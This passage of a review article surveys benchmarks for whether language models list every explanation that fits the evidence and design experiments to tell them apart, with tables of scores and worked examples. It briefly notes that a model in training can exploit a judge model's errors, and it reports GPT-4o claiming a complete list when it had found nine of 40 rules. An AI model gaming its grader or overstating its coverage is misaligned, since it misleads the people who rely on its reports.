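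He and colleagues, who also used their measures to train models, found some evidence that diversity is useful. Hypotheses that scored higher on generalizability and added more diversity were usually more likely to pass the hidden tests. But these scores have no maximum, so they can't show how many explanations a model has missed.

### Counting against a complete list

To count missing explanations, a grader needs the whole admissible set. *HypoSpace* uses three kinds of puzzle that are small enough for a computer to list every solution:

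- **Causal graphs.** Disturbing one variable changes everything downstream of it. The model sees the results of several disturbances and proposes graphs that would produce them.
- **Block structures.** The model sees a grid from above and proposes stacks of blocks that would look like that. Blocks cannot float. If three squares are occupied and each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 structures fit.
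- **Boolean rules.** The model sees which parents and offspring have a trait, and proposes rules such as "the offspring has it if the mother does and the father doesn't".

For $N$ proposals and an admissible set $H_O$, the three scores are

$$\text{validity} = \frac{\text{proposals that fit}}{N}, \qquad \text{uniqueness} = \frac{\text{proposals not made before}}{N},$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{fitting proposals not made before}}{|H_O|}.$$

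In most of the experiments, $N$ equals the size of the admissible set, so a perfect model could find everything.

Suppose a model makes six proposals about the $10 bag of fruit: ten apples, eight apples and one orange, ten apples again, six apples and two oranges, seven apples and two oranges, and eight apples and one orange again. Seven apples and two oranges would cost $11, but the other five proposals fit, so validity is 83%. Four of the six don't repeat an earlier proposal, so uniqueness is 67%. The model has found three of the six possible combinations, so coverage is 50%.

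Seven models took the test at three levels of difficulty. Each cell gives coverage at the easy, medium and hard levels:

| Model | Causal graphs | Block structures | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 72%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 95% | 100%, 72%, 47% |
| Grok 4 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 89%, 51%, 37% |
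| DeepSeek-R1 | 98%, 93%, 80% | 96%, 99%, 85% | 83%, 54%, 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78%, 65%, 51% | 100%, 78%, 49% | 70%, 48%, 24% |
| GPT-4o | 61%, 38%, 7% | 59%, 31%, 14% | 38%, 27%, 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24%, 18%, 2% | 19%, 9%, 6% | 29%, 15%, 11% |

Low coverage can have different causes. On the hard Boolean puzzles, 68% of GPT-4o's proposals fitted the evidence, but it mostly repeated the same few rules. Claude Opus 4 repeated itself too, but its larger problem was that only 37% of its proposals fitted.

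Three models were almost perfect on the graphs and blocks, so they also attempted larger puzzles, with 160 causal graphs or 125 block structures to find. Every proposal they made was valid, but their coverage fell:

| Model | Version tested | 160 causal graphs | 125 block structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 72% | 65% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 58% | 79% |

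A reader who checked GPT-5's graphs one by one would have found no mistakes and no sign that 46 others were missing. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may well find more of the valid graphs. But even if every graph in a list is valid, that is no evidence that the list is complete.

*HypoSpace* also includes a case from real biology, involving six yeast genes that help move material around the cell. Biologists had disabled the genes singly and in seven pairs, and recorded whether the yeast survived. A computer listed every Boolean rule consistent with the results. The list shrank as results from more pairs were included, and it shrank most after adding the result for one pair that the yeast cannot survive losing together.

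GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every rule on the list, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 86%. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B proposed no rules that fitted. The paper's introduction mentions more than 100 valid hypotheses, but every score in this test is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that the models had only seven rules to find. If so, the case shows that several rules can fit real data, but it hardly tests whether models can cover a large set.

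### Why repeated sampling misses rivals

*HypoSpace* offers a mathematical explanation for low coverage. Suppose someone asks a model the same question $N$ times in separate conversations, and the model gives explanation $h$ with probability $p(h)$ each time. The chance that $h$ never appears is $(1-p(h))^N$, so the expected number of different explanations is

$$E[C_N] = \sum_{h \in H_O} \left(1 - (1-p(h))^N\right).$$

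Now suppose that 160 explanations fit, but ten of them carry 98% of the probability. Those ten can add at most ten to the count. The other 150 share the remaining 2%, so on average 3.2 of the 160 answers (160 × 0.02) come from that group, and each adds at most one new explanation. The expected total is therefore at most 13.2. Asking another 160 times raises the limit only to 16.4. If the 150 are equally likely, each one appears about once in 7,500 answers.

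This argument cannot fully explain the results above. Independent sampling finds the most explanations, on average, when all of them are equally likely. With 160 equally likely graphs, 160 independent answers would include about 101 different ones, or 63%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found about 114 and 116. They could exceed 101 because their answers were not independent. The test's prompts include the model's earlier proposals, so it can avoid repeating them or work through the possibilities in order. When it still misses some, it may have lost track of which possibilities it had covered, returned to familiar answers or never produced a whole type of solution.

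The argument does apply when the answers are independent. For example, a user might ask the same question in several new chats, and GRPO usually samples each answer in a group separately.

A model that leaves out an explanation may still be able to produce it. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tests for this with 72 logic problems that have two, four or six solutions. In one condition, the prompt says that any solution is acceptable, and the researchers analyse 32 responses. In the other, extra facts rule out all but one solution. When any solution was acceptable, the models mostly gave the same few, but they could find others when the extra facts pointed to them.

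### The pull of simple explanations

Models often miss the more complicated explanations. On the hard Boolean puzzles, GPT-5 found 68% of the rules with up to three logical operators (such as "and", "or" and "not"), but neither it nor the other six models found any with four or five. On the hard causal puzzles, Claude Opus 4 found 71% of the graphs with up to three arrows and 36% of those with more.

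Models can also stop too soon and misjudge how much they have covered. In another *HypoSpace* experiment, 40 Boolean rules fit a single observation, and three models explained their reasoning as they listed them. GPT-4o found nine and claimed to have covered them all. Grok 4 found 22 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23, and both stopped because they judged they had listed enough. GPT-4o's mistake is more harmful in a report, because a reader who believes the list is complete has no reason to look further.

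A different test rewards models for choosing simple explanations. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) describe invented worlds with categories and subcategories, leave out some facts, and ask the model to propose hypotheses that explain the observations. If Amy, Sally and Polly are cats and all three are cute, "all cats are cute" explains all three observations. Listing each cat as cute also accounts for them, but only by repeating them. The dataset, InAbHyD, contains over 2,000 such questions.

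It has two standards of accuracy. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it also matches the simplest set of hypotheses. A separate quality score is the average number of times the observations rely on each hypothesis, divided by the same average for the simplest set. In one example, the simplest set has three hypotheses, including "all rodents are mammals", and the observations rely on each of them three times. A model might replace the rodent hypothesis with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and add an unnecessary claim that all cats are hairy. The observations rely on its five hypotheses 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, an average of 2, so the quality score is 2/3, or 0.67.

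With one missing fact and a single level of subcategories, all the models Sun and Saparov first tested were right more than 80% of the time by either standard. With several missing facts and two levels, most fell below 50%. At four levels, each of these models still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but seldom with the simplest set. A later version of the study added o3 and GPT-5.4, which did better than Llama 3 70B. In simple worlds, they almost always explained all the observations but matched the simplest set noticeably less often. Common mistakes included reversing a relationship, as in "all mammals are cats", and restating an observation as its own explanation.

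*HypoSpace* would give credit for a complicated explanation that fits the evidence, while InAbHyD's stricter standard would mark it wrong. A report can satisfy both by listing every explanation that fits and then naming simplicity as the assumption that favours one of them.

### When two explanations count as two

A model's measured coverage depends on which explanations the grader counts as the same. *HypoSpace* treats two Boolean rules as the same if they differ only in the order, grouping or repetition of their parts, so "mother and father" counts as the same rule as "father and mother". But it counts "mother" and "mother, or both mother and father" as different rules, although they give the same answer for every family.

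This greatly inflates the count. Two parents who each either have or lack the trait can be combined in four ways, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of offspring. One observation rules out half of them, so the 40 rules in the experiment above make at most eight different sets of predictions. A model that gave one rule for each set would cover every difference that observing more families could reveal, but it would score at most 20% on coverage. The extra rules matter only if they describe different biological mechanisms that some other experiment could tell apart.

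A grader shouldn't merge explanations just because they make the same predictions in one type of experiment. Suppose one causal graph is $A \to B \to C$ and another adds an arrow from $A$ directly to $C$. In these puzzles, disturbing a variable affects everything downstream of it, so both graphs predict the same result for any single disturbance. But if researchers held $B$ fixed while changing $A$, $C$ would respond only in the second graph. Someone planning to block $B$ would need to know which graph is right.

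He and colleagues' rule compares only predictions, so it can reject important rivals. Newton's mechanics and general relativity give nearly the same predictions for most everyday motions, so on a test set of such motions the rule would count the second theory as a repeat of the first. The rule also has a problem with yes-or-no puzzles, because once two hypotheses give different answers for an input, no third hypothesis can give a new answer for that input.

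*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests whether models can find causes planted in large datasets. It counts two hypotheses as distinct if they involve different variables, a different form of relationship or different conditions, but not if they differ only in wording, size or direction. This rule works for that task because the direction is part of what makes a claim about a cause right or wrong. The rule would not suit a list of rival explanations, because it would count "violent games make children more aggressive" and "violent games make children less aggressive" as one entry.

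In a report, it seems best to count two explanations separately if some possible observation or action would turn out differently depending on which is true. The report can group explanations that the available experiments cannot tell apart.

### Building one rival and a test against it

A language model can show that a question is open by giving one explanation that fits the evidence and leads to a different answer, so it doesn't always need a complete list. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests this with small causal models whose variables are either 0 or 1.

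Suppose $A$ and $B$ were equal in every experiment so far, and $Y$ always matched them. If the model is told that $Y$ copies $A$, it could answer that $Y$ might copy $B$ instead. It could then suggest setting $A$ to 1 in a case where $B$ is 0. $Y$ would be 1 if it copies $A$ and 0 if it copies $B$.

The real puzzles have more variables, and their rules combine several causes. The model receives the data and one causal model that fits. It must write another that also fits but behaves differently, name a variable to set, and identify a case in which the two would then disagree. A program runs both causal models to check the answer. This table compares the success rates with how often the same systems could build a fitting causal model from the data alone. Each column covers 100 puzzles in which the order of the variables is hidden:

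| Model | Built a fitting model from the data alone | Given one, built a rival and a separating test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 95% |
| Grok 4 | 15% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 84% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7% | 36% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0% | 18% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0% | 3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely found an explanation by itself, but when it had one, it almost always found another. The successful answers usually kept most of the original and changed a small part, and Batzoglou cautions that the task tests local editing, not a broad search for alternatives. A rival with a completely different structure may be much harder to find. Even so, if a slightly edited explanation also fits, the evidence leaves a question open.

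Every puzzle in this task has a rival, so the scores don't show whether a model would admit that it couldn't find one. In a separate version of the puzzles, Batzoglou added data until no rival from language models or two search programs still fitted. These puzzles could serve as a control, though a failed search doesn't prove that no rival exists.

### From puzzles to open questions

*HypoSpace* does not claim to evaluate real scientific discovery, and Sun and Saparov don't claim that success on their questions carries over to real tasks. He and colleagues think their measures could extend to explanations in ordinary language, but only with reliable ways to work out what each explanation predicts and to judge whether two explanations mean the same thing. An explanation such as "the company lost customers because of its reputation" doesn't give definite predictions the way a program does when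 it runs.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 real investigations taken from research papers, company accounts, accident reports and engineers' descriptions of computer failures. A language model removes the conclusions from each case and keeps the facts. The model being tested might see a sudden run of server errors with incomplete logs, and propose that memory is leaking or that two processes are waiting for each other.

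There is no complete list of hypotheses to check answers against, so a model judge compares two answers to the same case and picks the better one. It uses six criteria, including how broad the set of hypotheses is and how much the hypotheses differ. It judges each pair once in each order, and Zhong and colleagues convert the results into ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated highest, with GPT-5.4 close behind. All three rated above the hypotheses extracted from the original documents.

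The judge's overall ranking agreed with the experts' ranking on the order of about 95% of pairs of models, but only about 76% in biomedicine. When the judge instead scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, at least 95% of its scores in the scientific fields were 4 or higher, so the scores barely distinguished good answers from mediocre ones. Comparing answers in pairs solves that problem but shows only which list is better, not how many serious explanations both lists omit.

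HypoArena also tests breadth in only 363 of its 988 cases, those from finance, computing and accidents, where the model must give several hypotheses. In the other 625, which come from scientific papers, it gives only one. The accident cases could allow a more direct measure, because investigators often established a cause. A grader could count how often that cause appears in a model's list.

Four models took both this test and the rival-building task, and their order changed considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the four at building a rival causal model but the worst in HypoArena, where it ranked thirteenth of 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was third of the four on the puzzles and first in HypoArena. Four models are too few to measure a correlation, and the judge may have preferred longer or more polished answers, but this comparison gives no reason to think that puzzle scores predict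 performance on open questions. A low puzzle score is probably more informative than a high one. A model that misses a quarter of the solutions to a puzzle with fixed rules should not claim to have listed every possible cause of an accident, but a model that finds them all may still lack the knowledge to think of the right cause.

*Searching for What Matters* combines realistic variables with answers that a program can check. Its 15 datasets each have at least a million rows and together contain 351 planted causes of outcomes such as customers leaving. The system sees only the data, and the grader checks its claims by changing variables in the hidden causal model. The best system found 51% of the causes, and the coding agent Claude Code found 39%. When the best system missed a cause, it had usually identified a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong. The task is harder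 than listing the solutions to a small puzzle, because nobody tells the system which relationships to consider. But the planted causes can all be true at once, so the test measures how widely a system searches, not whether it recognises competing explanations of the same evidence.

In open-ended work, asking a model for variety can also make its list worse. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) describes a small pilot in which a model had to match facts from tables to the right concept in a large catalogue. Each hypothesis about what a fact meant was used to retrieve 200 candidate concepts. With one hypothesis, the candidates included the right concept 63% of the time. Four hypotheses from ordinary random sampling raised this to 74%, but four from a prompt asking for diversity reached only 66%. The hypotheses from the diversity prompt overlapped less, but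 each was less likely to retrieve the right concept.

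## Testing whether models can use experiments to separate rival explanations

A list of rival explanations shows what is still open. Choosing between them requires a discriminating experiment, one whose result would differ depending on which explanation is true. To use one, a model has to work out what each explanation predicts, pick an experiment where the predictions differ, and drop the explanations that the result contradicts. Recent tests examine these steps separately, and their results differ on which step models fail most often.

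### How much an experiment should teach

Expected information gain measures how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty on average, before anyone knows the result. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments this way in 1956, according to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024). The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_h P(h)\log_2 P(h),$$

which is 0 bits when one explanation is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. For an experiment with possible results $y$,

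$$\text{expected gain} = H(\text{before}) - \sum_y P(y)\,H(\text{after } y).$$

Take the feverish patient again, with a 60% chance of appendicitis and a 40% chance of a kidney stone. The entropy is 0.97 bits. Suppose a urine test finds blood in 90% of patients with a stone and 20% of patients with appendicitis. The overall chance of finding blood is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%, and Bayes' rule gives the rest:

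| Result | Chance of this result | Appendicitis afterwards | Kidney stone afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 48% | 25% | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| No blood | 52% | 92% | 8% | 0.39 bits |

The average entropy after the test is 0.48 × 0.81 + 0.52 × 0.39 = 0.59 bits, so the expected gain is 0.38 bits. Taking the patient's temperature again would gain nothing if both conditions cause the same fevers equally often.

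The gain also depends on the starting probabilities, as *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) illustrates with two tests for the same condition. If appendicitis were already 95% likely, the urine test would provide only 0.08 bits of information on average. Finding blood would then lower the probability of appendicitis to 81% and leave the doctor less certain than before, even though the expected gain is never negative.

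The best experiment also depends on the question. In one example from *Optimal experimental design*, a sensor measures a substance spreading from an unknown source. The best sensor position for locating the source differs from the best position for predicting how much of the substance will later reach a particular spot.

The calculation needs a prediction from every explanation on the list, so it cannot properly include an entry for "something else".

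### Fixing a system without finding the fault

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, built a test in which they could compute the result of every possible experiment. Each system is a simulated network of 20 genes that switch one another up or down. Three outside signals also affect the genes, and the network produces three measurable traits. One hidden fault makes at least one trait abnormal. The fault is either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is permanently on. All names are invented, so a model cannot recall the answer from its knowledge of biology.

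The models work as agents, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. They can block genes, raise or lower gene activity, and switch on signals, in up to 31 experiments. An agent must name the fault before it tests a "rescue", an intervention meant to return the traits to normal, so it can't use a successful rescue to revise its diagnosis.

All seven models scored higher on rescue than on diagnosis. On 20 systems of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescued every system but scored only 55% and 35% on diagnosis. A model can rescue a system without diagnosing it because the fault may act through other genes. If a gene stuck at low activity fails to switch on a second gene, raising the second gene's activity can restore the trait while the first stays broken.

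Perhaps the systems were impossible to diagnose. To find out, Gogleva and colleagues simulated every possible fault in each of 60 systems, kept the ones that would produce nearly the same initial readings as the true fault, and then simulated all the available interventions on them. They found three kinds of system:

| What the evidence allows | Systems | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true fault fits the initial readings | 14 | 31% |
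| Other faults fit, but experiments can rule them all out | 39 | 30% |
| At least one other fault fits, and no available experiment can rule it out | 7 | 12% |

The agents did no better when the initial readings left only one possible fault, so the existence of rival explanations cannot be the only difficulty. In the last group, the right response would have been to report all the faults that remained, but the agents had to submit a single fault, so even a perfect investigator would have had to guess.

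This classification assumes knowledge of how the genes were connected. Gogleva and colleagues had that knowledge and could calculate what each fault would do. An agent had to infer the connections from the same experiments, and different combinations of network and fault might produce the same results. "Resolvable" therefore means resolvable by someone who knows the network, but not necessarily from the agent's own data.

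### Meeting the right evidence and missing its meaning

In 43 of the systems, at least one experiment could separate the true fault from a rival. In those systems, 24.1% of the experiments the agents chose could do this, only slightly more than the 19.2% for random choice. The comparison is a little harsh because experiments that separate two wrong candidates don't count, though an agent that doesn't know the answer may have good reason to run them. Trying every gene once is also a sensible way to start and would produce a rate close to chance.

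Even so, the agents ran at least one discriminating experiment before committing to a diagnosis in 91% of sessions on these systems. This is weak evidence of good planning, because if one experiment in five is discriminating, an agent choosing at random would run at least one in 16 tries about 97% of the time. More surprisingly, the agents diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of the sessions where they had discriminating evidence. That evidence usually came from changing a single gene or signal, and a typical agent ran 16 more experiments after first seeing it.

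In one session, an agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each time, the reading was closer to what the true fault predicted than to what a fault in G008 predicted. Fourteen experiments later, the agent blamed G008 anyway, and its rescue worked. None of its single-gene tests up to that point had met the study's threshold for a decisive result. After committing to the diagnosis, it ran one that did, and the reading was 0.60, where the diagnosis predicted 0.79.

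Agents got the diagnosis right 71% of the time when they had pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down, but 4% of the time when they had pushed it in only one direction. A stuck gene might explain this pattern, since raising a gene that is stuck high should change little while lowering it should change a lot. But agents that already suspect the right gene are also more likely to test it thoroughly, so the comparison doesn't show that two-way testing produces better diagnoses.

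### Taking away help one step at a time

To find where the reasoning breaks down, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models evidence from finished investigations and gradually withdrew help.

The easiest question gave the model two possible faults, the reading each one predicted, and the reading observed. The model had to say which fault the result supported or answer "undetermined". When the predictions were clearly different, the seven models were right 97% to 100% of the time. Six of them also did well when told to start with one fault as a working hypothesis and then keep or change it. The seventh, DeepSeek V3, kept its hypothesis in only 74% of the cases where the evidence supported it.

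The harder questions used the full record of an investigation, typically 22 experiments. All the models read the same 43 records, nearly all of them from Claude Opus 4.6. At first the prompt gave the two possible faults and what each predicted for every experiment. Then it gave the faults without the predictions, and finally it gave neither and asked for the fault. The last column shows how each model did on the same systems when it ran its own experiments:

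| Model | Faults and predictions given | Faults given | Neither given | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record when someone else had worked out the predictions. Without the predictions, every model did much worse, and DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5 barely beat the 50% expected from guessing between the two faults. The typical drop was 35 points, both in this test and in a repeat with records from Qwen 3.5.

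Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the weak step is working out what each rival explanation predicts. Most of the results in the table fit that conclusion, but Qwen 3.5 did better with no faults named than with two. With 43 records, the difference could partly be chance, or naming a plausible wrong fault may have misled the model. Its 77% score suggests that most of the records contained enough information for a correct diagnosis, which partly answers the concern that they were impossible to solve without knowing the network.

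The last two columns also show that poor experiments contribute to the failures. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of the systems from its own experiments and 37% from someone else's.

### Failing to call a result uninformative

The same study included 43 questions in which the two faults predicted readings no more than 0.03 apart. According to the prompt, noise of up to about 0.05 was common, so the right answer was "undetermined". The models gave that answer only 30% (GPT-4o) to 53% (GPT-5.1) of the time. They usually picked the fault whose prediction was nearer to the actual reading.

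Suppose one fault predicts 0.52, the other predicts 0.54, and the reading is 0.55. The second prediction is nearer, so a model picks the second fault. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, the likelihood ratio is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(0.55-0.52)^2-(0.55-0.54)^2}{2\times 0.03^2}\right) \approx 1.6.$$

If the two faults were equally likely beforehand, the second is now 61% likely. By contrast, the smallest gap between predictions among the clear questions is 0.14, and with that gap a reading that exactly matches one prediction gives a ratio of more than 50,000.

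The models' answer is partly defensible on a literal reading of the question. The prompt asked which fault the result "supports", and under the Law of Likelihood a ratio of 1.6 does support the second fault, though very weakly. But the prompt also mentioned the noise and offered "undetermined" as an option, and a reader told only that "the result supports the second fault" would take it for a real finding.

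The mistake also changed what the models said they believed. When they started with a working hypothesis and could call the result "uninformative", they switched to the other fault in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases. With the full records, where the predictions were missing and many answers were close to guesses, the seven models chose "undetermined" in one of their 301 combined answers. So a model that interprets clear evidence almost perfectly may still be unable to recognise when evidence is inconclusive, and a test with only clear cases would not reveal the problem.

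### Choosing the experiment or interpreting it

In another study, *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) attribute failure mainly to the choice of experiments. They gave 13 models a budget for finding the direct causes of an outcome. To tell a direct cause from one that acts only through another variable, a model needs a controlled experiment, which changes one variable and holds the others fixed.

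In tasks with linear effects, Liu and colleagues traced 94.4% of the errors they could attribute to the design of the experiments. Their method works through the steps in order, so if an agent never tests a variable properly, the error counts as a design error. The method can't show whether that agent would also have misread good evidence. In a separate experiment that supplied the evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks when the results came from controlled experiments, but in 9 when they came from experiments that did not hold the other variables fixed.

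The two studies can be reconciled because their tasks differ in how much work it takes to derive predictions. In one, if everything else is held fixed, only changing a direct cause changes the outcome, whatever the rest of the network looks like. The predictions are therefore the same in every task, and a model only needs to run the right comparison. In the gene networks, the predicted effects of a fault depend on connections that the agent has to infer. Interpretation is probably harder than design when predictions take work to derive, and easier when they don't.

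*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) asked ten models to identify how a catalyst drives a simulated reaction, given 20 possible mechanisms and five rounds of experiments. After each round, software fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data and reported how well each fitted, so the models did not have to do that calculation.

Two language models graded the agents' written reasoning. Every agent was good at updating its list of plausible mechanisms from the fit scores. The weaker ones fell behind at designing an experiment to separate those mechanisms and predicting its result under each one. In one case, two agents had the same short list. One proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, because one mechanism needs an extra molecule of it and should slow down or stall. The other added some of the reaction's product and wrote vaguely that this might affect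 one mechanism and not another. Chemists' ratings broadly agreed with the grades for prediction, but less consistently with those for experiment design.

The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified more mechanisms than two standard methods for choosing experiments. A program that approximated expected information gain did better still, but it had an advantage because it could simulate each mechanism before choosing an experiment.

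*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a related task. An agent can run up to 15 experiments to find out why a system such as a greenhouse or data centre is producing less, and must then recommend a fix and explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at both in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

Across all 12 models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct account of the cause. Recent models also did poorly when two independent causes each explained part of the loss. GPT-6 Astra fixed 6% of those systems and GPT-6.1 Sol fixed none, mostly because agents seldom recommended fixes for both causes. Finding one real cause doesn't rule out another, so an agent that treats all explanations as mutually exclusive will stop looking too early.

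### Revising an explanation as evidence arrives

An agent that chooses its own experiments may never see the evidence that would change its answer. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in one part of its test by fixing the order of the evidence. In that part, a model has to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. It sees 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and answers after each turn. The full benchmark draws on 27 datasets and tests eight language models.

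In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. It moved from a wrong first answer to a right final one in seven episodes, and from right to wrong in two. Based on the accuracy figures, about 326 of the first answers were wrong, so the later evidence corrected roughly 2% of them. Changing answers often didn't help Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model, which did so in 48% of its episodes and never reached the right group.

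Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation. That may be right, but a model that doesn't know enough about hacker groups would also keep giving a wrong answer. Showing each model all the evidence at once in a new conversation would help distinguish the two explanations. If a model did much better, its first answer had probably kept it from finding the right one. The models also ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, or set to the minimum in one case. They had to name one group at every turn, so they couldn't report that the first few clues fitted several groups.

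In other parts of the benchmark, the models chose what to ask or test, for instance when diagnosing a patient. As an episode went on, the share of their actions that a model judge considered relevant fell from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Part of the fall is because harder cases last longer. The judge also compared each action with the correct answer, so it could have marked a question meant to rule out a rival explanation as irrelevant.

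A larger study found similar problems in scientific work. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science. The tasks ranged from running standard simulations to identifying unknown metal ions by adding chemicals to a solution. They analysed 626 written records of the agents' reasoning. In 68% of the records, the agent collected some evidence it never used. In 71%, it never updated a belief. Contrary evidence led to a new hypothesis in only 26%.

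The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. Some of the percentages are also hard to interpret as failure rates, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to replace it, and running a standard simulation may not involve a hypothesis. Unused evidence was most common in the routine tasks, at 82%, and least common in the tasks that required testing hypotheses, at 60%. Failing to respond to contradictory evidence is a more direct sign of a problem. In 23% of the records for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B, evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor considered an alternative.

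### What written reasoning can show

The figures from Ríos-García and colleagues also depend on how a model interpreted the records. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the study, labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and marked the links between steps. Human experts checked 25 of the records and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links in them.

That is reassuring about the links Claude marked, but evidence counts as unused when it has no link to a later step. Claude read the text in short, overlapping stretches and had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure about. If it missed a link between a result and a conclusion many steps later, the result would wrongly count as unused. One unused result is also enough to put a whole record in the 68%, so longer investigations have more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool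 calls and had the highest rates of both unused evidence (81%) and revising a hypothesis after contrary evidence (41%).

Salimi and colleagues treat written reasoning as a model's output and don't assume that it records the model's internal computation. A model might use a result without mentioning it, or cite one that didn't affect its answer.

Reasoning that looks better does not always lead to better answers either. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to work through the steps of the task explicitly, the graders gave all nine higher average scores for their predictions. Changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, with no clear gain or loss for any model.

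The studies agree most closely that, in both the gene networks and the chemical reactions, models could often use evidence once they were given the comparison, but had trouble producing the predictions to compare. This finding doesn't depend on judging prose. A simulator can check a written prediction. If a model writes that blocking a gene should give a reading of 0.40 under one fault and 0.70 under another, a program can compute both numbers and run the experiment. The prediction may still be right by luck, but it is at least specific enough to be proved wrong.

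## Where the correct answers for training and grading come from

Training can reward a model for listing rival explanations only if something can check the list. For the $10 bag of fruit, a few lines of code can try every combination and keep the six that fit. Nobody can do the same for the patient with a fever. Researchers get their correct answers from four kinds of source:

| Source | What goes in | What label comes out | Main cost | Where it fails |
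|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver or enumerator | The evidence and a closed set of explanations | Every explanation that fits, or a proof that a question is unsettled | Computing time, which climbs steeply with size | Nobody can write down the set, or its assumptions are wrong |
| Simulator with a hidden truth | A program that generates the evidence | The true explanation and the result of any experiment | Building and checking the program | The truth alone doesn't show which rivals also fit |
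| Experts | A real case | A diagnosis, a causal graph or a marking guide | Specialists' time | Experts disagree, or all miss the same rival |
| Model judge | An answer and marking instructions | A score or a preference | Little per answer | The judge makes errors, which a model in training can learn to exploit |

Many tests combine them. Leban and colleagues, for example, ran identification software on the hidden graphs that their CausalDS generator produced.

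### Corr2Cause and its labels

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, an early large test with labels from an enumerator. It has more than 200,000 questions. Each question lists the correlations among two to six variables and makes a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim follows, assuming there are no hidden variables.

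Suppose $A$ and $B$ each correlate with $C$ but not with each other. Only the collider $A \to C \leftarrow B$ fits this pattern, so the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose all three variables correlate, but $A$ and $B$ become unrelated once $C$ is held fixed. Two chains and a fork fit this pattern, but $A$ causes $C$ in only one of the three, so the same claim is invalid.

A program produces these labels in four steps:

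1. Generate every causal graph with two to six variables, treating graphs that differ only in the variables' names as one. There are 6,325.
2. Work out which independences each graph implies.
3. Use these to group the graphs into Markov equivalence classes. There are 2,376.
4. For each class and each pair of variables, test six kinds of claim, such as "A directly causes B" or "A and B have a common cause". Label a claim valid if it is true in every graph in the class.

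With three variables, this gives 90 questions and only three valid claims. These claims, all about the collider, are that $A$ causes $C$, $B$ causes $C$, and $A$ and $B$ have a common effect. The computation grows quickly with more variables, since going from five to six raises the number of graphs from 302 to 5,984.

The label "invalid" covers both refuted and unsettled claims. In the collider example, "C causes A" is refuted because it is false in the only graph that fits. In the second example, "A causes C" is unsettled because it is true in one graph out of three. A model can get full marks on Corr2Cause without telling these cases apart. The program already has all the graphs, so it could easily output "true in all", "true in some" or "true in none".

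### Near-chance scores, then fragile gains

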